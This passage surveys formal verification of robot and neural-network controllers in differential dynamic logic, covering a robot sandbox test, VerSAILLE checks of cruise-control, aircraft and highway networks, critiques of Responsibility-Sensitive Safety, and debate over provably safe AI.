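- memory isolation, so that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's data
- the drivers that read the sensors and operate the motors

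About 150 lines of HOL4 specify what the drivers must do, but engineers write the drivers without proving that they meet this specification. The specification requires every sensor reading to equal the true value, and the final theorem treats each reading as a single exact number. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could represent sensor error in principle, but their theorem does not use them.

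### The robot test

They tried the sandbox on a small commercial robot whose laser sensor could be off by up to 3 cm and detected about 94% of obstacles. Control cycles took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the sensor's driver was written in Python. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it. One controller was deliberately faulty and jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox engaged the fallback when the robot was about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

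That gap is smaller than the sensor's largest error. Bohrer and colleagues had allowed about 3 cm for sensor and actuator uncertainty and adjusted the measured distance because the real robot needs about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed, whereas the modeled robot stops instantly. Both corrections come from calibration and are not part of the theorem. The test is good evidence that the sandbox can run on cheap hardware without stopping the robot too early, but it provides much less evidence about how often a missed obstacle would cause a crash.

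In simulation, they also deliberately violated the model's assumptions, using large sensor disturbances and an obstacle that moved maliciously. In the model, d′ = −v, so only the robot's own motion changes the distance. The monitor detected the violations, and the fallback started as a best effort, without a guarantee from the theorem. According to the paper's text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but a figure caption describes these runs as collisions that the environment caused.

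## Learned controllers and the critics of proof-based safety claims

A learned controller is usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than rules an engineer wrote. A controller monitor can already catch the network's bad decisions while the machine runs, but the machine then needs a fallback, and nobody knows in advance how often it will need one. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) instead check all of a network's possible decisions before deployment.

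Other tools either analyze the network without the physics or analyze both together for a fixed time, usually seconds. A dL proof can cover unlimited time, but KeYmaera X was not designed to reason about thousands of network weights. VerSAILLE, the method in the 2024 paper, uses dL for the physics and a network verifier for the network.

### From a proved envelope to a safe network

The running example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Write p for the gap, s for the speed at which the gap is closing, B for the strongest braking and T for the longest time between two decisions. VerSAILLE then takes three steps:

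1. Prove a control envelope in dL. Here the car may always brake fully, and it may coast or choose another acceleration if there is enough room. The loop invariant is p > 0 and s² ≤ 2Bp, which means that full braking can still prevent a collision.
2. Derive the controller monitor from the envelope with ModelPlex. For coasting, the monitor requires p − s·T > s²/(2B), so that the gap left after T seconds is still longer than the braking distance.
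3. Search for an input that lies inside the invariant and for which the network's output fails the monitor. If the verifier shows that there is none, the network always stays inside the envelope.

In the paper's experiment, B is 100 and T is 0.1. Suppose the gap is 5 and is closing at 25. Full braking needs 25²/200 = 3.125, so the state is inside the invariant. Coasting for one cycle leaves a gap of 2.5, which is less than the 3.125 needed to stop, so a network that coasts here fails the check.

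The guarantee has no time limit, even though the search checks single decisions. The envelope permits every action the network picks, so the induction in the envelope's proof covers the network too. Teuber and colleagues make this precise by writing the network as a hybrid program and proving that the original safety theorem still holds when this program replaces the envelope. States outside the invariant need no check because the modeled system never reaches them.

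Existing network verifiers could not perform the third step because they accept only linear conditions in a simple standard form. The term s² is not linear, and real monitors combine many conditions with "and" and "or". The paper therefore adds a second method, Mosaic, which divides the inputs into regions, encloses each curved condition between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier.

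The straight lines can produce false alarms, so Mosaic rechecks each apparent violation against the exact condition. This is feasible for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear on each small piece of its input space, so the exact check involves only a few variables. Mosaic reports a violation if and only if there is one. It also avoids repeated work. In one aircraft example, naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

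### What the checks found

For a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units, the check found unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs, some of which led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds of retraining, the network passed everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with little difference in speed, where an emergency brake can take over. Checking the retrained network took between 70 and 277 seconds, depending on the settings. The only competing tool that proved anything on this example took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, on 0.009% of the states.

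The paper gives no units for these values. If they are in metres and seconds, a B of 100 is about ten times the braking power of an ordinary car, so the experiment is more a test of the method than of any real vehicle.

The researchers also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew 30,000 simulated steps without a crash, yet the check found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulated gusts were uniformly random, so the dangerous sequences almost never occurred.

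The most demanding case was a set of existing networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, related to ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. Each network has 270 ReLU units and selects one of nine advisories to the pilot. The envelope came from an earlier proof by Jeannin, Mitsch and others. The table shows the results by previous advisory.

| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions | Hours |
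|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
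| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network switches its advice to a descent. Six seconds later the two aircraft are dangerously close. The number of regions is a poor measure of risk, because regions differ in size and nobody has estimated how often aircraft would enter them.

The two "safe" results also cover only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, and they leave out the advisory "clear of conflict". When Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, they used a less complete search and found unsafe advice from both networks as well.

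### A highway network and its simulator

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the method to highway driving in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, a successor paper without Mitsch. They proved an envelope safe for a car in a single lane with other cars ahead or behind, allowing the car's reaction time and braking power to vary within bounds during the trip. They then checked networks trained in highway-env, a driving simulator supplied by the organisers of a research challenge.

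The first problem, which appeared before any verification, was that the "brake" action in the supplied networks lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and speed up. The written specification described real braking, so a proof based on it would not have covered these networks. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that brakes, coasts or accelerates directly.

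The check returned 14,917 unsafe regions for this network. Simulations starting in those regions produced 538 crashes with the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. In a separate test with hard braking, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all of which started in states where a crash was avoidable. With a monitor and a fallback, it crashed in none. A shield, which picks the action the network ranks highest among those the monitor accepts, also prevented every crash.

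The network's training had included little hard braking, so Prebet and colleagues trained a second, smaller network in traffic where cars often made emergency stops. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard braking. The check still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from them produced 8,713 crashes under hard braking. This is probably the best evidence in these papers that a controller can do well in tests and still have serious faults.

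In a few of the simulated crashes, the car hit the one in front even though it braked fully, which the dL theorem rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator calculates motion in time steps, which were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps. Prebet and colleagues treat their model as correct throughout, but they acknowledge that in practice the simulator may sometimes be right and the model wrong.

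### What VerSAILLE needs

VerSAILLE needs an envelope that somebody has already proved. CESAR can generate some envelopes, and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* uses language models to propose control strategies. Its instructions allow a strategy to depend on a special starting point or the signs of constants, as long as these assumptions are stated.

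The theorem covers most common types of network, but the tool handles only ReLU networks. The largest that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 units. The inputs are physical quantities such as gaps and speeds. A network that steers from camera images would need a much larger check and a formula that relates pixels to the road. The result also applies only to the network that was checked. After retraining, engineers can reuse the dL proof but have to repeat the network check.

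Another gap is that the theorem treats the network as a function on real numbers, while a processor rounds. If two advisories have almost equal scores, rounding could change which one wins, and the deployed network would make a decision that nobody checked. A runtime monitor with VeriPhy's sound machine arithmetic can catch such a decision if there is a fallback. Prebet and colleagues ran their monitors in Python without VeriPhy's compilation guarantees, so their experiment does not close this gap.

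### Can anyone specify what a camera should see?

Outside critics mostly address proof-based safety in general rather than Mitsch's work. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, support formal methods but list obstacles to using them on AI. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they doubt that anyone could name all the relevant variables. A model that allows for every conceivable behaviour avoids this problem but produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. They also ask how to specify a component that distinguishes humans from other objects, since no formula defines what a pedestrian looks like.

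Their reply is to specify the whole system instead of the component. "Keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to write down without referring to machine learning, and the robot proofs on passive safety use almost exactly this specification. The designer should also look for assumptions about the environment that are enough for safety and that the car can check as it drives, which is close to what ModelPlex does.

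The reply solves the problem of writing the specification, but the car still has to measure the distance. If its camera misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no distance to check, and every formula it evaluates may still be true. VerSAILLE has the same weakness because it takes the gap as given. Perception remains in the trusted computing base, and engineers need other evidence for it, such as the measured rate of missed obstacles.

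### A proved driving rule on an icy road

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, and two co-authors raise a problem that remains even when the car detects everything. They examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The Mobileye researchers consider it infeasible to guarantee that a self-driving car will never be in an accident. They aim for rules that would prevent all accidents if everyone followed them.

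An RSS rule pairs a condition the car can check now with a response, such as braking, that is safe whenever the condition holds. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how a car can use such a rule to switch from its ordinary driving software to a simpler controller, much like a ModelPlex monitor with a fallback. Strauss and Mitsch verified and tested RSS in a 2023 case study, *Slow Down, Move Over*, so criticism of the rule applies to Mitsch's work more directly than the other objections do.

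For a car following another, the rule requires a gap of at least:

```
v·ρ  +  a·ρ²/2  +  (v + a·ρ)²/(2b)  −  w²/(2m)
```

The follower's speed is v, its reaction time is ρ, its maximum acceleration during that time is a, and its guaranteed braking is b. The leader's speed is w and its maximum braking is m. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last gives the leader's.

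Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculate this gap for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a half-second reaction time. If the follower can count on braking at 0.6 g and the leader brakes at no more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, the gap is 40.5 metres. If the follower might be on ice and manage only 0.05 g, it is 695 metres. A car that always allowed for ice would be safe, but people would not want to ride in it or drive near it. Worn brakes, hills, curves and wet tyres also change the required gap, sometimes during a stop.

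They also found that the formula is wrong in some cases because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose both drive at 25 m/s, the follower brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second without accelerating first, and the leader brakes at 4 m/s². The follower needs about 52 metres to stop and the leader 78, so the formula permits a gap of zero. But the leader slows down first, and the follower gains a metre on it before their speeds match. If they start half a metre apart, they collide, even though the follower's calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. An attempted dL proof that allowed these braking values would have failed, exposing the problem, because dL requires safety at every instant of the motion.

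The objection about ice is harder to answer. A dL proof can leave braking power as a symbol, as Prebet and colleagues do, so that one theorem covers both dry roads and ice, but someone still has to choose the value for the road the car is on. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small domains, such as "flat dry highway" or "possible ice on a hill", and proving safety within each. The car then uses weather, maps and prior probabilities to determine which domain it is in. Near freezing, for instance, it would plan for ice before driving onto a bridge.

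This keeps the proofs intact but moves the uncertainty into the choice of domain, as Koopman and colleagues say. They leave the mathematics of switching between domains to future work. The approach also cannot help in every case. In their most extreme example, a car slides down an icy valley road while the car ahead, which has slid partway up the other side, slides back down towards it.

Other drivers raise the same difficulty. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of these rules, states that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about how other vehicles behave. The proofs make those assumptions explicit, but drivers can still violate them.

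### Guarantees about the world at large

The broadest objection concerns a more ambitious programme, which Dalrymple and colleagues propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They would equip each AI system with a mathematical model of how it affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have made stronger claims, including that provably safe infrastructure could stop a bioterrorist at every stage.

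Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete symbolic rules. He notes that engineers formally verified the design of the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard computing, but that the proof did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor. He argues that precisely predicting harm from DNA would require simulating a virus and a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic makes the same point about biology and compares what is missing to a thousand years of progress in the field.

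Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour "over short periods of time". Mitsch's theorems about tanks, robots and learned controllers are all about approximations, as Dickson expects, but they have no time limit, which contradicts the second part of the claim. Such an approximation is usable for a following car because a few equations describe the motion, one inequality defines safety and a sensor measures the gap. Nobody has the equations, inequality or sensor needed for the claim "this DNA sequence is harmless".

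Dickson's argument is less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues than to Tegmark and Omohundro. He describes the whole programme as seeking failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask for quantitative guarantees that take uncertainty into account. A claim that a risk is below one in a million can be made without certainty, but it needs a model good enough to calculate the risk, and for biology Dickson's objection applies to that model too.

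The best argument for the programme is that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible, instead of trying to verify existing ones. Tegmark gives a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group took a network that had learned to add numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This avoids having to verify the network itself, at least for tasks that a short program can do. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

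Tegmark goes further and argues that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, as it bans the sale of drugs without them. The comparison supports quantitative evidence better than proof, because drug regulators rely on clinical trials that estimate risks from a sample of patients, rather than deriving a drug's safety from a complete model of the body.
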